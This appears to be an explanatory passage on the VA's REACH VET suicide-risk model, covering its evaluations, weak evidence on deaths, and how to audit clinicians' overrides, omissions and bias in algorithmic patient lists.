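REACH VET gives each hospital a shorter list. At seven hospitals that government auditors examined for GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), the June 2021 list had 16 to 46 names. A coordinator has a week to find the right clinician for each veteran. The clinician then has another week to look for gaps in the veteran's care, contact them and write a note. The VA chose to show clinicians which clinical variables contributed to each veteran's risk.

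Of 351,234 listings between February 2017 and June 2021, 72% were of veterans the model had already listed, and more than 1,400 veterans were listed over 20 times. Repeat listings are expected because the model uses two years of records. Clinicians can decide whether a veteran who is listed again needs more outreach. Staff at all seven hospitals told GAO that they already knew most of the listed veterans. However, 76% of all listed veterans had no earlier warning flag for suicide risk on their records, so staff may have known many of them as patients without considering them at high risk.

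By June 2022, clinicians had evaluated the care of 99% of listed veterans and tried to contact 99%. These figures come from notes that staff complete, so they do not measure how carefully anyone reviewed the care. In September 2021, 89% of contact attempts succeeded, according to McCarthy's slides, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. In an article carried by Government Executive, some coordinators told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to engage veterans who did not respond.

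The VA did not randomise REACH VET, so McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, had to find other comparisons. The share of listed veterans with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points from the six months before listing to the six months after. But the model tends to pick people at their worst, and many would have improved anyway. Among veterans whom the model would have listed in 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, the share fell by 7 points. The researchers also subtracted the changes among veterans just below the cut-off, which were 4 points during the programme and 3 points before it:

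(10 − 4) − (7 − 3) = 2 percentage points

After adjustment for age and sex, the estimated reduction was 5 points. This is more than double the unadjusted estimate, which is a reason not to rely on its exact size. New safety plans also became more common among veterans who had not had one.

The programme has not been shown to reduce deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, found no association between the programme and suicide after 6, 12 or 24 months. They estimate that detecting a 10% difference in suicides over a year would take about 1.4 million patients, so the study could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

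These results all concern the original model, which REACH VET 2.0 replaced in June 2025, according to McCarthy's slides. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* reports that the new version no longer uses race or ethnicity. The new model will select a somewhat different group of veterans, who may respond differently to a call.

### Was it the explanation or the review?

Neither programme shows whether reviews would work as well if clinicians saw only a name and a percentage. In the STORM trial, clinicians could see the risk factors of patients in both groups, and what varied was the requirement to review and the label that went with it. In REACH VET, the list, the risk factors, the clinician's review and the phone call were all introduced together, and GAO notes that the evaluation could not test them separately.

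A service could separate the effect of explanations from that of compulsory review by requiring a review of every listed patient and choosing at random which hospitals see the risk factors. Because deaths would be too rare to serve as the main measure, the researchers could add invented patients who should not be listed and count how many the reviewers at each hospital remove. To test whether explanations help when review is optional, they would need two more groups of hospitals, one that sees the risk factors and one that doesn't.

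### Judging overrides

The share of listings that reviewers override is a poor measure of how well they review. In the example, the nurse removed 80 of the 400 patients reviewed, and 60 of those removals were right. A nurse who removed 80 patients at random would have the same override rate, but only about 16 of those removals would be right.

Recorded reasons are more useful, provided that each one leads to a check:

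| Reason for the override | What an auditor checks | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| An entry is wrong or out of date | The original document | Correct the record and recalculate the score |
| A real value replaces an assumed one | The measurement and its date | Look for other patients with the same gap |
| The score leaves out a relevant fact | Whether similar patients got the same decision | Consider adding the fact to the rule |
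| The patient declined | The note of the conversation | Offer the service again if things change |
| There were not enough places | The number of places that day | Report a shortage, not a clinical decision |
| Clinical judgement | A second reviewer's independent decision | Discuss any disagreement |

If most overrides end up under "clinical judgement", the list of reasons is probably too short or the reviewers too rushed to use it.

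Auditing only the overrides would miss the wrong listings that the nurse accepted. In the example, 20 of the 320 accepted patients were wrongly listed, so a random sample of 80 accepted patients would include about five of them. The second reviewer should not see the first decision, because people tend to agree with earlier decisions.

A service also needs to review a sample of the patients left off the list. If the software left off 49,000 people and 1% of them belonged on the list, it missed 490, but a random sample of 200 would contain only about two of them. A sample of patients just below the cut-off would probably include more, but it can't show how many the software missed in total, so a service needs both kinds of sample. Omissions matter a great deal for REACH VET because most patients who go on to die by suicide have no accurate risk classification, according to *Characterizing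 veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high suicide risk*.

Patients' later outcomes don't reliably show whether a nurse was right to override a listing, because the override affects who gets the calls, and the calls can change the outcomes. Suppose 12% of the patients a nurse accepts later go into hospital, and so do 12% of those the nurse removes. The nurse seems to have been unable to tell which patients were at greater risk. But if the calls cut admissions among accepted patients from 20% to 12%, the nurse had picked correctly. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patients without the calls.

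Rare outcomes make this harder still. Harris and colleagues found that about 0.05% of the veterans on a month's REACH VET list died by suicide. A clinician who decided that none of them needed help would appear to be right in about 99.95% of cases.

The STORM trial suggests a partial solution. The VA randomly varied the threshold for mandatory review, which created groups of similar patients who did and did not have to be reviewed. A service with too few places could similarly use a lottery for borderline patients when two reviewers disagree, then compare the results a year later. A lottery would be hard to justify for a patient both reviewers thought was in danger.

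### Corrections and bias

An override that corrects an error depends on a fact that someone else can check, and the same override should apply to every patient for whom that fact is true. Overrides can introduce bias when reviewers apply a reason to some patients but not others, or when the reason has little to do with need.

Suppose that, among patients with the same scores, reviewers remove 30% of those from poor areas and 10% of those from richer areas, usually because the patient is "unlikely to answer the phone". The reviewers may be right, but the service exists to help people who are likely to end up in hospital, and those who are hard to reach may need it most. An auditor should ask whether anyone tried to ring the removed patients, and whether reviewers also removed patients from richer areas who had missed as many appointments.

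Override rates alone do not show whether reviewers treat groups fairly. Rates can differ for a good reason, as when GPs took patients off the shielding list because of past gestational diabetes. All of those patients were women, and removing them corrected a fault in the data. Equal rates can also be unfair, because if a score underrates one group, as the cost-based algorithm did with Black patients, reviewers would have to add more patients from that group to correct it.

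Figures about who benefits also need a comparison. At Guy's and St Thomas', 49% of the diabetes patients whom the rules classed as high risk and moved up were from ethnic minority groups. Shelford Group presents this as a step towards reducing inequality. It may be, but the group does not give the share of minority patients on the whole diabetes list. If that share was also about 49%, the rules moved minority patients up at about the same rate as other patients.

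The outcome records used to check a risk score for bias can themselves be biased. *Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among veterans* (2023) examined 84,473 patients with high STORM scores. Black patients were less likely than White patients with similar scores to have a recorded overdose or suicide-related event in the next six months. This gap could mean that STORM overestimates Black patients' risk, in which case reviewers should remove more of them from the list. It could also mean that Black patients had as many overdoses but VA staff recorded fewer of them. Before changing the score or the advice to reviewers, the VA would need to compare deaths, which are much less likely to go unrecorded.
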